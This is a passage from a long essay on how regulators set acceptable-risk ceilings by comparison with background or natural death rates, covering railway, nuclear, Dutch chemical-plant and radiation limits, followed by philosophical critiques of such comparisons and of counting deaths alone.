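Otway and Cohen were cautious about their own curves, because a line fitted to three points can shift a long way if one point moves. Their exponents are therefore no better as laws than Starr's, and they offered them only as a test. Gough reports that Otway, writing with another colleague a year later, thought Starr was probably right in principle that voluntariness and benefit matter. That judgement did not extend to the disease yardstick, which Gough says many researchers have rejected because people's reactions also depend on the type of injury and on whether a hazard is familiar,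 dreaded or catastrophic.

So Starr didn't show that people judge technologies by comparing them with disease. A regulator can still decide to do so, and several have.

### Railways and the death rate of children

European railway engineers have a rule called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between about 5 and 15, which the rule puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system must not raise this rate noticeably. In practice, it may add at most 1 death a year to the 20 expected among 100,000 children, an increase of 5%. The usual explanation for the 5% is that a person may depend on about twenty technical systems at once.

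The limit is also very close to the 1 in 114,000 that follows from Starr's figures, although it comes from a different death rate and a different fraction.

Accounts differ on what "endogenous" means. Ordinarily, an endogenous death has a cause inside the body, so the rate would include disease. Some descriptions of the railway rule instead count deaths that involve technology, such as accidents with vehicles, machines or sports equipment, and leave out disease and congenital conditions. In the United States in 1990, about 24 in every 100,000 children aged 5 to 14 died, about 10 of them from accidents of any kind. The rule's figure of 20 per 100,000 is plausible for all deaths in a rich country at that time but about twice the rate for accidents. Whichever definition is given, the rule in effect uses a rate that includes disease.

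If the rate covered only deaths from technology, 2 in 10,000 would be too high, and the limit would be too loose by the rule's own logic. With a base rate of 10 in 100,000, 5% would be 1 in 200,000.

The rule has less force than many accounts suggest. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, included it in guidance to EN 50126, the main standard for railway safety. The edition that made it well known, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (1999), ceased to apply in July 2020. Its replacement has two parts, and the current first part, *Railway Applications* (2017), has no annex on the rule. The draft of the second part, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2015), put the rule in an "informative" annex, which is not binding, alongside two alternatives, the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable and the French principle that a new system should be at least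 as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The published version, *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), expressly does not define safety targets for particular railways.

The draft describes three ways to set safety requirements: follow an accepted code of practice, copy the requirements of a similar system, or estimate the risk explicitly. A numerical ceiling matters mostly for the last of these, so an engineer can comply with the standard without looking up a child's chance of dying. Global Railway Review, a trade magazine, describes the use of such a ceiling in Switzerland, where the Federal Office of Transport recommends the approach for projects that can't comply with every statutory rule. The builders then have to show that no passenger or employee faces an unacceptable individual risk as a result.

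### American reactors

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals under which living near a nuclear power plant should add no significant risk to a person's life and health. It set two limits to define "significant". For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of dying in other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

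In 2023 the National Center for Health Statistics counted 222,698 deaths from accidents and 613,352 from cancer, in a population of about 335 million.

- Accidents: 222,698 ÷ 335 million ≈ 66.5 per 100,000, and 0.1% of that is about 1 in 1.5 million a year.
- Cancer: 613,352 ÷ 335 million ≈ 183 per 100,000, and 0.1% of that is about 1 in 550,000 a year.

If 100,000 people live within ten miles, about 183 of them die of cancer every year anyway. The goal would let the plant add one cancer death every five or six years, or 11 over a 60-year working life. Among a thousand people living within a mile, it would allow one prompt death in about 1,500 years.

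The commission set these goals for itself and its staff, and a plant doesn't lose its licence for missing one. Analysts rarely recalculate the percentages. They use fixed values of 5 in 10 million for prompt deaths and 2 in a million for cancer, based on death rates from around the time of the policy. Often they don't calculate deaths at all, because it is easier to check that an accident is expected to damage the reactor's core less than about once in 10,000 years of operation, and to treat that as sufficient evidence that the cancer goal is met.

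### Dutch chemical plants

In the Netherlands the limit has legal force. In the 1980s the government adopted a policy that a new hazardous installation, such as a chlorine works or an LPG depot, should not expose people living nearby to more than a one-in-a-million chance a year of death from an accident. Since January 2024 the limit has been part of the decree on the quality of the living environment, under the Environment and Planning Act. Earlier decrees set the same figure. The limit applies to homes, schools, hospitals and other places where people are vulnerable.

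The usual explanation for the Dutch limit of one in a million a year is based on natural deaths. The lowest death rate in the Dutch population, among children of about 10 to 14, was roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and the government set the limit at 1% of that. It is hard to know how much the death rate influenced the decision. One in a million was already a popular figure among regulators, so officials could have started from it and worked out the 1% afterwards.

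Engineers calculate the risk at each location for an imagined person who stays there all year without shelter. They draw a line around the plant where this risk is one in a million, and nobody may build a house inside it. Most actual residents run a smaller risk than the calculated one because they go to work and can close their windows.

### Natural radiation

For radiation, the reference is the dose people receive from rocks, food and cosmic rays. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from regulated sources, leaving aside medical treatment. When it set this limit in 1990, one of its reasons was that natural sources other than radon give people about the same amount, with at least twice as much at high altitudes and in some other places. European and British law and American federal rules all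 use the figure. (In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its radiation limits and the assumption that risk is proportional to dose.)

At a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the annual limit of 1 millisievert carries a risk of 1 in 20,000. If everyone in Britain in the early 1990s had received the full limit, about 2,850 people would have been expected to die from each year's dose. Almost nobody receives that much, because operators must also keep doses as low as they reasonably can, and the limit covers all regulated sources combined.

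Radiation protection is the best example of a more general approach called natural standards. These are based on what living things have survived over geological time, rather than on what a society has tolerated over decades, as in Starr's method. Gough describes proposals to limit chemical residues and heavy metals to the levels archaeologists find in digs from representative periods, or to allow a little more than the natural level. A regulator who stays near the natural level doesn't need to know how the harm increases with the dose, or whether there is a safe threshold, which is an advantage where nobody can count the victims, as with small doses of radiation.

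Many synthetic chemicals have no natural level, so basing limits on natural levels would either ban them altogether or give no guidance. Natural exposure also doesn't fall when people add to it, as Gough notes, so every permitted amount adds to the total. Some natural levels are themselves harmful, which is why British officials advised householders to reduce radon.

### Comparing the ceilings

| Rule | Background used | Share allowed | Ceiling for one person in a year |
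|---|---|---|---|
| Railway rule | Children's death rate, 2 in 10,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| US goal for accidents | Accidental deaths, 66.5 in 100,000 (2023) | 0.1% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| US goal for cancer | Cancer deaths, 183 in 100,000 (2023) | 0.1% | 1 in 550,000 |
| Dutch limit | Children's death rate, 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| Public dose limit | Natural radiation without radon, about 1 millisievert | about 100% | 1 in 20,000 |

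The loosest ceiling is 75 times higher than the strictest. Some of that difference is reasonable, since the dose limit has to cover many sources and a Dutch limit covers one plant. But the table also shows that a ceiling depends just as much on the share of the background rate that regulators allow, and they cannot work out from a death rate whether that share should be 0.1%, 1% or 5%. If the American commission had used the railways' 5% for cancer, a reactor could expose its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 11,000 a year. Choosing a share means judging what risk is small enough, and the comparison with natural deaths can make that judgement look more like a measurement than it is.

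### The case for a fixed ceiling

Even an arbitrary limit can be useful if everybody knows it in advance. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, ultimately opposes a single acceptable level but explains well why people want one. Designers get a clear target. Regulators argue about values once, when they set the standard, and afterwards their technical staff can check compliance without making a political decision about each plant. Members of the public can see how well the state protects them without understanding how chlorine tanks work.

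A limit based on background death rates can also be the same for every industry. If a chemical plant and a railway both have to keep the risk of death below 1 in 100,000, neither gets a weaker limit because it has better lobbyists or because its accidents attract less attention. A common limit is also a reasonable answer to the complaint that governments focus on newly discovered carcinogens and neglect larger dangers.

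The strongest argument, in my view as in that of many regulators, is about individuals.

A calculation of lives saved per pound can justify a plant that is very dangerous to the few families beside it if protecting them would cost enough. Under the Dutch rule, nobody may build a house where the risk is above one in a million, however valuable the plant is to everyone else. Basing the limit on the death rate of children makes it stricter, because children have the lowest background risk and the same added risk raises theirs by the largest proportion. An extra risk of 1 in 100,000 raises a child's chance of dying within the year by 5%, compared with 0.02% for a man of 80, whose chance is already about 1 in 20.

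### Past risks as a guide to what is right

Fischhoff and colleagues object to methods that treat the risks a society has lived with as a guide to the risks it should accept. People may have put up with a danger because they didn't know about it or had no choice. If someone worked in a mine because there was no other employer nearby, that is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. In Gough's summary, the group later argued that the revealed preferences method is politically conservative, ignores who bears the risk and who gets the benefit, and assumes that people had full information and used it well. Gough adds that when researchers have asked people directly, most have said that current risks are too high.

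Otway and Cohen point out that people decide according to the dangers they perceive, which death statistics do not measure. For example, a table of deaths cannot show what drivers in 1920 believed about cars.

This objection is a serious problem for Starr's yardstick, but less of one for the Dutch limit. A government that lets a hazard add 1% to a child's risk of death doesn't have to believe that the existing risk is right or that anyone consented to it, only that 1% is a small addition. The objection does apply to the dose limit, insofar as that limit treats living with natural radiation as a reason to accept the same amount again.

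But whether to accept a risk depends on the alternatives as well as its size. Fischhoff's 1994 article illustrates this with a rule that limits the risk at a plant's boundary to one in a million over 70 years, or 1 in 70 million a year, which is 70 times stricter than the Dutch limit. The people living at the boundary might include a middle-aged worker who chose the place for its cheap housing and short commute, and a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant arrived. The rule treats them identically, although only the worker gets anything in return. Fischhoff also cites a survey of the standards used by government and independent bodies, which the US Environmental Protection Agency carried out after losing a court case over vinyl chloride. The agency concluded that "No fixed level of risk could be identified as acceptable in all cases".

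### Many small shares

A limit on each technology doesn't limit the total. The railway rule at least takes this into account by allowing each system only 5% of the background rate, but twenty systems that each used their full allowance would double the death rate, from 20 to 40 per 100,000 children, even though each added "little". Nobody keeps a list of the systems that a given child depends on, so nobody would know when there were twenty.

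The Dutch limit applies to each installation separately, so a house just outside the lines of three plants could face a risk close to three in a million without any plant breaking the rule. Such cases are probably uncommon, and it would take a hundred plants around the house to double a child's background risk. The dose limit avoids the problem on paper because it covers all regulated sources together, but someone then has to estimate the combined dose. Regulators can do that for radiation, which has a common unit and relatively few large sources. Combining the risks from every machine, vehicle and chemical that a person meets in a year would be much harder.

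### Higher death rates, looser limits

A ceiling set as a percentage of the background death rate rises when more people die. At the death rates Engels cited, a rule that let a factory add 0.1% to the death rate would have allowed 31 deaths a year per million residents in Liverpool and West Derby, against 22 in England and Wales as a whole. The rule would have given the least protection to the people whom bad housing was already killing.

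The American goal for accidents has the same weakness. Accidents killed about 40 in every 100,000 Americans in 1986 and 66.5 in 2023. Using the newer rate would raise the ceiling for reactor accidents by about two-thirds. Most of the increase comes from drug overdoses, which death certificates usually class as accidents. Poisonings, nearly all of them involving drugs, accounted for about 100,000 of the 222,698 accidental deaths in 2023. A rise in fentanyl deaths is no reason to relax the standards of a nuclear plant, and the fixed values that analysts use prevent this.

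A fixed limit stops following the death rate meant to justify it. In much of western Europe the death rate of children aged 5 to 14 has fallen to about 1 in 10,000 a year, half the figure in the railway rule. Recalculating would cut the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. Keeping the old limit allows a new system to add 10% to a child's risk of death. An engineer who updates it has to explain why better treatment of leukaemia should require safer trains, when a risk of 1 in 100,000 still kills the same number of children.

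### What an individual ceiling leaves out

All of these ceilings limit the risk to one person, so they don't depend on how many people a technology exposes. Dutch officials have long recognised this for disasters, so alongside the individual limit they used a guide value under which an accident that kills ten or more people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred or more no more than once in 10 million years.

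That helps with a chlorine tank near a town, but not with a small risk spread over a very large number of people. The risk to each person from one year of krypton-85 releases from Sellafield is 1/750 of the Dutch limit and 1/7,500 of the railway limit. It would meet every limit in the table, but the expected number of deaths would be six.

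## The view that comparison alone cannot make a risk acceptable

Several philosophers and psychologists of risk think that no limit or ratio could settle whether to accept a risk like the one from Sellafield's krypton-85. They object to inferring that a risk is acceptable because it is smaller than one people already live with. They can agree that the risk to each person is tiny, and they need not think that deaths from technology are worse than deaths from disease.

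### The sheer size fallacy

Hansson (2004) named this step the sheer size fallacy, in a short essay on ten bad arguments that are common in public debates about risk. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People accept risk X.
2. Risk Y is smaller than risk X.
3. So people should accept risk Y.

The climate scientist Judith Curry's blog post *Fallacies of risk* reprints Hansson's examples, in which someone tells the public to accept a chemical because it is less dangerous than lightning, or a technology because a meteorite is more likely to kill them. Both premises can be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody is choosing between the chemical and lightning. If a government bans a pesticide, lightning will kill as many people as before. Hansson argues that a comparison of risks can guide a decision directly only if the risks belong to "alternatives in one and the same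 decision". For a pesticide, those are other pesticides, or ways of growing the crop without one.

The word "accept" is also a problem. Hansson points out that people live with some large risks because they have to, and choose others for their benefits. Nobody has agreed to the risk of lightning, and people try to reduce it by going indoors in thunderstorms and putting conductors on church towers. People do choose to drive, but they accept the danger together with the journey, and would prefer the same journey with less danger.

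The argument also works equally well for each additional chemical. A thousand chemicals that each carried half the risk of lightning would all pass the comparison, but together they would carry 500 times the risk of lightning.

People seldom say outright that a comparison alone makes a risk acceptable. In Econlib's *Risk and Safety*, the Wildavskys rank the risk of cancer from tap water below the risk of death by lightning, and the harm, "if any," from pesticides in food lower still. They use the comparison to answer people who overestimate these dangers, which is fair. Often, as with the minister's letter about fallout, the reader concludes that the risk is acceptable and the writer can truthfully deny having said so.

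### Larger risks and natural ones

Hansson's list also includes the converse sheer size fallacy, which is to argue that people who reject one risk should also reject any larger one. Suppose a country bans a food dye that gives cancer to one person in a million, because another dye colours sweets just as well. It would be absurd to conclude that the country should also ban a leukaemia drug that kills one patient in a hundred, since the patients it cures would die without it.

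Another mistake is the fallacy of naturalness. The philosopher Moldovan (2018) describes two forms of the general argument, known as the appeal to nature. The first concludes that a natural thing is good because everything natural is good, and the second that an unnatural thing is bad because everything unnatural is bad. Applied to risk, a person following the first form would accept radon because it comes out of the ground, and a person following the second would refuse a vaccine because it comes out of a factory.

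Both sides of the argument about natural deaths can make the mistake of judging a risk by whether it is natural. A defender of a nuclear plant may treat background radiation as harmless because it is natural, and then treat the plant's smaller dose as harmless too. An opponent may object to the plant only because it is artificial, and never test their own cellar for radon, which is natural. Moldovan thinks the deeper problem is that "natural" has no identifiable meaning. That may be too strong, but it has some support in death certification, where deaths from malaria are classified as natural and deaths from snakebite as accidents.

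### Choosing among options

These criticisms rest on the claim, made by Fischhoff and colleagues in 1980, that people only ever accept or refuse a risk as part of an option. Fischhoff later gave the example of a driver who may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car, but may also put off going home until well after the bars close if waiting is little trouble. Neither choice reveals a level of risk that the driver accepts in general. Fischhoff thought people forget this so easily that they might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk".

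Here is an example with invented numbers. Lightning kills one person in 4 million each year, and two decisions come up.

| Decision | Option | Chance of death | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which spray to use on apples | Spray A | 1 in 10 million a year for each eater | Full harvest |
| | Spray B | 1 in 100 million a year for each eater | Same harvest, same price |
| Whether to replace a failing heart valve | Operate | 1 in 50 | Cures the survivors |
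| | Don't operate | 3 in 10 within a year | Avoids surgery |

The growers should refuse spray A, even though it is less than half as dangerous as lightning. If 10 million people eat the apples, spray A kills about ten of them in a decade and spray B kills one, so choosing A would kill nine more people with no benefit. The operation is 200,000 times as dangerous as spray A, but most patients should accept it because it cuts their chance of dying from 30% to 2%.

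Different alternatives could change both decisions. If spray B cost an extra £90 million a year, each death it prevented would cost £100 million, and spray A might be the sensible choice. If somebody invented a tablet that cured the valve and killed only one patient in 5,000, the operation would become a bad choice. Yet spray A and the operation would be as dangerous as before, both in themselves and compared with lightning.

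The weak point of this account is that someone has to draw up the list of options, and a company that wants to use spray A can leave spray B off. Even a complete list may hold only bad options. Fischhoff notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses "tolerable" for risks that people put up with until a better trade-off turns up. Hansson (2017), in *Five caveats for risk–risk analysis*, likewise says that people facing an unsatisfactory trade-off should look for new solutions that make it unnecessary. This is good advice, but it doesn't specify how long to look.

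### Krypton-85 and the choice of denominator

Sumner and Gilmour, who worked in radiation protection, came to a similar view, though Sumner had used the comparison himself in a book on radiation risks before changing his mind. They were answering officials who had called the risk to individuals from Sellafield "vanishingly small" and had calculated that a year's discharges from the whole site would add only 0.03% to the dose the world receives in a year from natural background radiation.

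We can convert that percentage back into deaths. The krypton-85 dose was 27 billionths of a sievert, about 1/100,000 of the yearly background dose, so the background dose must be about 2.7 thousandths of a sievert.

- World dose from background: 4.5 billion people × 0.0027 sieverts ≈ 12 million man-sieverts a year.
- Share from Sellafield: 0.03% of 12 million ≈ 3,600 man-sieverts.
- Expected deaths: 3,600 × 5% per sievert ≈ 180.

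These deaths would be spread over the hundreds or thousands of years that the officials' estimate covered. Their number is the same quantity as the 0.03%, and few people would call it vanishingly small.

Sumner and Gilmour mainly object that the denominator is arbitrary, since any number of deaths looks small beside a large enough one. The minister's 25 fallout deaths were 0.02% of British cancer deaths, about 0.004% of all British deaths, and about 0.00005% of all deaths in the world. But they were also about ten times the two or three deaths that lightning causes in Britain each year. A writer can therefore pick cancer to reassure people or lightning to alarm them.

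They also object that the comparison sets preventable deaths beside deaths that are "either not immediately preventable or not preventable at all". This is too strong, since the cancers that tobacco caused were avoidable too. The objection works better if it is about the decision, because cancelling the bomb tests would not have reduced deaths from tobacco.

Sumner and Gilmour's most telling example is asbestos. Mesothelioma is a rare cancer that asbestos causes, so doctors can tell which workers the asbestos harmed. Britain treats it as an industrial injury that deserves compensation, and nobody tells a shipyard worker's widow that mesothelioma is a tiny fraction of all cancers. If the comparison is acceptable only when nobody can identify the victims, its appeal depends on not knowing who they are. Sumner and Gilmour expected that genetic tests would one day show which cancers radiation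 had caused, and thought the case for accepting those deaths would then collapse.

To counter the argument from small individual risks, they imagine a gunman who has vowed to kill one Londoner at random. Each Londoner's risk is one in several million, yet the police should plainly stop him. The analogy is a little unfair, because the gunman intends to kill and benefits no one. The Sellafield case is closer to that of a food company that knows one jar among 7 million is poisoned but doesn't know which. The tiny risk to each customer would be a poor reason for not recalling the jars, at least if a recall were cheap.

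The *de minimis* principle holds that people may disregard a sufficiently small risk. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that it has no place in a theory of how people should decide. They say that applying it means either ignoring risks that matter, such as the sure death of a person, or following a rule that people with limited time and information cannot use. Krypton-85 is an example of the first problem, because everyone exposed could disregard their own risk and somebody would still almost certainly die.

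All the death tolls in this case assume that no dose of radiation is harmless, which scientists dispute. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, quotes the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation specialists. In 1996 it advised against numerical risk estimates for doses below 5 rem (0.05 sieverts) in a year, on top of natural background, because zero health effects was "the most likely outcome". The krypton dose is nearly two million times smaller than that limit. Hansson calls the society's position untenable because harms too small to detect can still be real. His argument shows only that there may be undetected deaths. Someone who thinks the assumption has an even chance of being right should expect three deaths from the krypton instead of six.

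If the society is right, though, the krypton is acceptable because it is harmless, and there is no need to mention background radiation. If it is wrong, natural radiation is killing people too, perhaps several thousand a year in Britain by Sumner and Gilmour's estimate, and those deaths do not justify causing more.

The decision should have been based on comparing the operator's options, which were to release the krypton, capture it, or stop reprocessing and store the used fuel. Storage was a real option, since reprocessing isn't needed to generate nuclear power and, as Sumner and Gilmour note, only Britain and France did it commercially. If each prevented death is valued at the £1.83 million that British government departments used in 2016, capturing the krypton would have been worth up to £11 million a year, or up to £96 million at the £16 million that Thomas and Waddington suggested.

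Fischhoff's own test is stricter than this. He proposed that a technology is acceptable to a society only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member. He rejected the more usual standard, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The krypton fails his test because most of the people it reached got nothing from Sellafield. Yet £11 million shared among 4.5 billion people is about a quarter of a penny each, and it seems odd that the acceptability of the risk should depend on a payment nobody could deliver. Fischhoff also allows other forms of compensation, including reducing other risks, so an operator might pass the test by paying for something that made everyone slightly safer.

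Bo Lindell, a Swedish radiation protection expert whom Sumner and Gilmour quote, thought even this would not be enough. A person may accept a tiny risk to themselves and still resent knowing that somebody will die, and Lindell wanted that resentment to count too.

### Which comparisons an audience will accept

Companies were meanwhile learning that these comparisons made people angry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, commissioned a manual to help plant managers explain air pollution to their neighbours. The manual, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), sorts comparisons into five ranks, from most to least acceptable to an audience. The examples here come from the chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*.

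| Rank | Kind of comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, against an official standard, or as different bodies estimate it | The risk is 40% lower than before we installed the scrubbers |
| 2 | Acting or not acting, alternative solutions, the same risk in other places | Burning our waste carries this risk, and burying it carries that one |
| 3 | An average against a peak, one source of a disease against all its sources | The town would expect 500.15 lung cancers a year instead of 500 |
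| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, other specific causes of the same disease | Our emissions cause far less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Our emissions are less dangerous than your drive to this meeting |

The minister's letter would belong in the third rank, and the statement "far more people die of heart disease" in the fifth. The authors thought the remark about driving was almost sure to cause outrage, because it seems to imply that people who drive have given up their right to object to the plant. They were equally critical of a manager who tells mothers that the plant is safer than the peanut butter they feed their children.

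They also warned managers not to rely on published comparison figures, and their own manual contains an inaccurate one. In its worked example, a plant making ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, causes 0.007 extra cancers among 3,500 people over 70 years, or 2 chances in a million for each person. One of the manual's sample statements puts the risk of death by lightning at least 140 times higher. That would mean about 950 lightning deaths a year in the United States, where lightning killed fewer than 100 people a year in the 1980s.

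The ranking measures how much a comparison strains an audience's trust, not whether it helps anyone decide. Comparisons of alternative solutions rank only second, though Hansson thinks they are the ones that can guide a decision. Comparisons of cost per life saved rank fourth, though an official dividing a road budget needs them. A plant that has cut its emissions by 40% can use a comparison from the first rank even if it is still the most dangerous plant in the country.

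The ranking also did not predict very well what people would accept. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four diverse groups to judge 14 of the manual's statements and found no correlation between their judgements and the ranking. The statements comparing unrelated risks, which the manual ranked last, did relatively well.

Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had helped write the manual, replied in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They conceded that the criticism of such comparisons might have been misplaced, but gave reasons for caution. Roth and colleagues had used a single scenario, in which people advised a manager who was about to address a concerned community in a calm atmosphere. An angry or distrustful town might react differently. The fifth-rank statement also came with a disclaimer that its only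 purpose was to put the size of the risk in context. Managers often leave out this disclaimer and treat the comparison as proof that the risk is acceptable.

Peter Sandman, the third author, later described the manual's conclusions as "seat-of-the-pants" and agreed that research had not supported all of them, though he still stood by the advice on the worst comparisons. He recalled that the client had most wanted the tables of risks in the appendices, and that he and his coauthors wrote the rest to soften them.

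### A mock trial about asbestos

Slovic and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 117 people, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, acted as jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All the jurors learned that attending the school for three years increased a pupil's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million.

One group received only that figure. A second group also saw a table of other lifetime risks per million people, including 88,000 for smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 for a daily diet drink and 11 for a daily helping of peanut butter. This group also read testimony from an expert for the company, who said they would not worry about sending a child to the school. The last group saw all this and then read a reply from an expert for the school, who argued that the average reading might hide much higher peaks during repairs,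 that accepting one risk doesn't commit anyone to accepting a smaller one, and that children, unlike smokers, had no choice.

| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Average rating of the risk (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk figure only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure, the table and the company's expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of that and the reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

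The comparison persuaded people only until somebody criticised it. The experimenters note that the groups were small and the arguments brief. The criticism combined a logical objection with a factual one about peak exposures, so the jurors may have changed their ratings because they doubted the 0.23 figure, not because they saw a fallacy.

The comparison still had some value, and the fact that the reply worked does not make it right. Thirty jurors first saw only the bare figure, a risk of about one in 4 million, and rated it moderate. When they were then shown the table, 21 of them lowered their rating and none raised it. They had probably misjudged the size of the risk, and the table corrected them. Only two of them changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty, which is also reasonable, because whether the company exposed children to an unreasonable risk depends on what other insulation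 it could have sold.

What to do about the asbestos now is a separate decision, and leaving it alone may be the better choice. Slovic and colleagues report that technical studies generally found the risk to pupils to be far lower than the risk to the workers who would remove the asbestos. Suppose the school has 1,000 pupils, and removal would expose ten workers to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each. Leaving the asbestos in place would cause 0.00023 expected deaths for each intake of pupils, and removing it would cause 0.001. Removal would therefore take more than four intakes, or about thirteen years, to prevent more deaths than it caused, and this calculation doesn't require any comparison with peanut butter.

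### What comparisons can still do

The mock trial shows that comparison can legitimately be used to convey the size of a risk. According to the manual, most people have a good sense of how long three feet is but no sense of how dangerous a lifetime risk of 0.047 is. Comparison with a familiar risk helps, provided that the figures are sound and the speaker doesn't treat "small" as meaning "acceptable".

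People can also use comparisons to check whether someone is being consistent. The sheer size fallacy becomes a reasonable argument if one adds the premises that Y brings at least as much benefit as X, that avoiding Y would be at least as burdensome, and that the people at risk have as much say and as fair a share of the benefits. Anyone who accepts X but refuses Y under those conditions should explain why. This is perhaps the most charitable reading of Lord Rothschild's index of risks, which the journal *Nature* dismissed at the time as "the kindergarten of risk".

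When a comparison shows that someone's worries are inconsistent, there are two ways to resolve the inconsistency. Someone who worries about a nuclear plant but has never tested their house for radon could stop worrying about the plant or buy a test kit, and buying the kit is usually better. People who use these comparisons to calm an audience tend to mention only the first option. Fischhoff (1995) lists "show them that they've accepted similar risks" among the stages that risk managers go through, believing at each stage that it is all they have to do. The next stage is to show people that the technology is a good deal for them, which is at least relevant to whether the risk is acceptable.

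Comparison can still help people choose between real alternatives. Even Sumner and Gilmour, who concluded that anyone who rejects utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences) must insist on zero discharges, allowed that one might compare the deaths from a nuclear power station with those from a coal-fired one. They asked only that people do it "carefully, openly and honestly". Hansson's 2017 caveats cover some of what care involves. One has to count all the advantages and disadvantages of each option, not only the risks. Risks can be weighed against each other in more than one way, and decision-makers may give more weight to the direct effects of their actions than to remote and uncertain effects outside their responsibility.

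On this view, natural deaths do belong in the comparison whenever one of the options would change their number. Hospitals use ethylene oxide to sterilise surgical instruments, and the manual suggests that a manager could point out that closing the plant might kill more people through infection than its emissions ever would. If no other steriliser would do, those infections would result from closing the plant, whereas the closure would have no effect on deaths from lightning.

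## The view that causing deaths is a wrong that counting misses

The critics of the sheer size fallacy want people to compare real options, such as one spray with another. Some philosophers think that even a fair comparison of options can mislead if it only adds up deaths. Suppose the makers of the faulty heating boiler can spend £1 million on a recall that would save 15 customers, but instead give the money to a charity that prevents malaria deaths at £5,000 each. Compared with the recall, 15 more people die in boiler accidents and 200 fewer die of malaria, so 185 more people are alive.

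If a death counts the same whatever its cause, the firm has done well, but very few people would accept this as an answer to the 15 families. The firm put its customers in danger, so it owed them a protection that it did not owe to strangers with malaria, and it can't meet that duty by helping someone else. Someone who counts deaths can say that the firm should have done both. That is right if the firm could afford both, but it doesn't explain why most people think the recall has to come first if it couldn't.

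### Doing and allowing

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1984) described two cases in which saving five people means that one other person dies. In the first, you are driving to save the five from a rising tide when you hear that someone else is drowning elsewhere. You can't reach both places, so you go to the five and the other person dies. In the second, someone is trapped on the only road to the five, and you can get through only by driving over and killing that person.

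In both cases, if you drive on, one person dies and five live. Most people think you should drive on in the first case and must stop in the second. Foot explained this by saying that a person's right not to be interfered with is stronger than their right to be helped. On this view, a hospital that lacks the money to treat every heart patient is like the driver who can't reach both places, and a plant that releases a poisonous gas is more like the driver on the blocked road. Someone who defends the plant by saying that heart disease kills far more people treats the plant and the hospital as the same.

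The boundary between doing and allowing is not always clear. Suppose your financial adviser wrongly believes that you want to make a donation that would save a stranger's life, and you call just in time to stop the payment. It is hard to say whether you killed the stranger or failed to save them. A similar problem arises in engineering when a firm sells a valve with a fault that nobody could have known about, discovers the fault a year later and keeps quiet. The firm does nothing after the discovery, but it made the valve that kills people and sent it into their homes. Most people would probably treat this as causing the deaths, or as something nearly as bad. An inspector who misses the same fault seems to have allowed the deaths.

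The clear cases remain clear, but cases like these mean the distinction can't be expected to settle every argument about a known but uncorrected fault, which is a common kind of engineering failure.

### The victim's loss and the firm's conduct

This view is compatible with the deprivation account of why death is bad. The woman killed by the bursting boiler may have lost no more than the woman whose artery blocked, but the valve maker may still have acted wrongly. The wrong is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care toward people one puts at risk.

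Conduct can also be wrong when it harms nobody. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, imagines that Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table, without knowing whether it is loaded. Smith points it at Jones, pulls the trigger, and then finds that the magazine was empty. Jones was never in danger, but Smith should not have done it. A careful surgeon, by contrast, can lose a patient without doing anything wrong. A count of deaths would include only the surgeon's case.

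The pistol case is weaker evidence against counting than it looks. Someone who counts expected deaths can also condemn Smith, because as far as Smith knew, the gun might well have been loaded. The boiler firm's donation is a harder case for counting, because a count of expected deaths comes out in the firm's favour.

The statement "deaths from negligence are worse" is usually true if it means that somebody behaved worse, and usually false if it means that the victims lose more. A company that answers a complaint about its conduct with statistics on heart disease is responding to a claim about the victims' loss, which its critics may not have made.

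### Rights against being put at risk

Smith had a duty not to pull the trigger, so it is natural to say that Jones had a right that Smith not pull it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of such a harm still violates the victim's right. Judith Jarvis Thomson, another American philosopher, tentatively put forward and then criticised what she called the risk thesis, roughly that people have a right that others not impose a risk of harm on them, as well as a right that others not harm them. David McCarthy later adopted the thesis as a basic principle, while accepting that important enough reasons can override the right.

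One difficulty is to say what a risk does to the people who come to no harm. Suppose a dose of some toxin makes a quarter of the men who breathe it seriously ill. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argued that the 25% mostly reflects ignorance. He reasoned that the men who fall ill do so because of some characteristic they already had, and the others were never going to, so the risk is not itself a harm to each of them. Steigleder replies that nobody knows who has the characteristic, so anyone who releases the toxin has to assume that any of the men could have it, just as Smith had to assume that the pistol could be loaded.

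In some cases, a risk is plausibly a harm. If an airline lets a full plane take off with a technical defect that could stop an engine, it raises every passenger's chance of dying. Steigleder agrees with the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein that it makes sense to call this a harm even if the plane lands safely.

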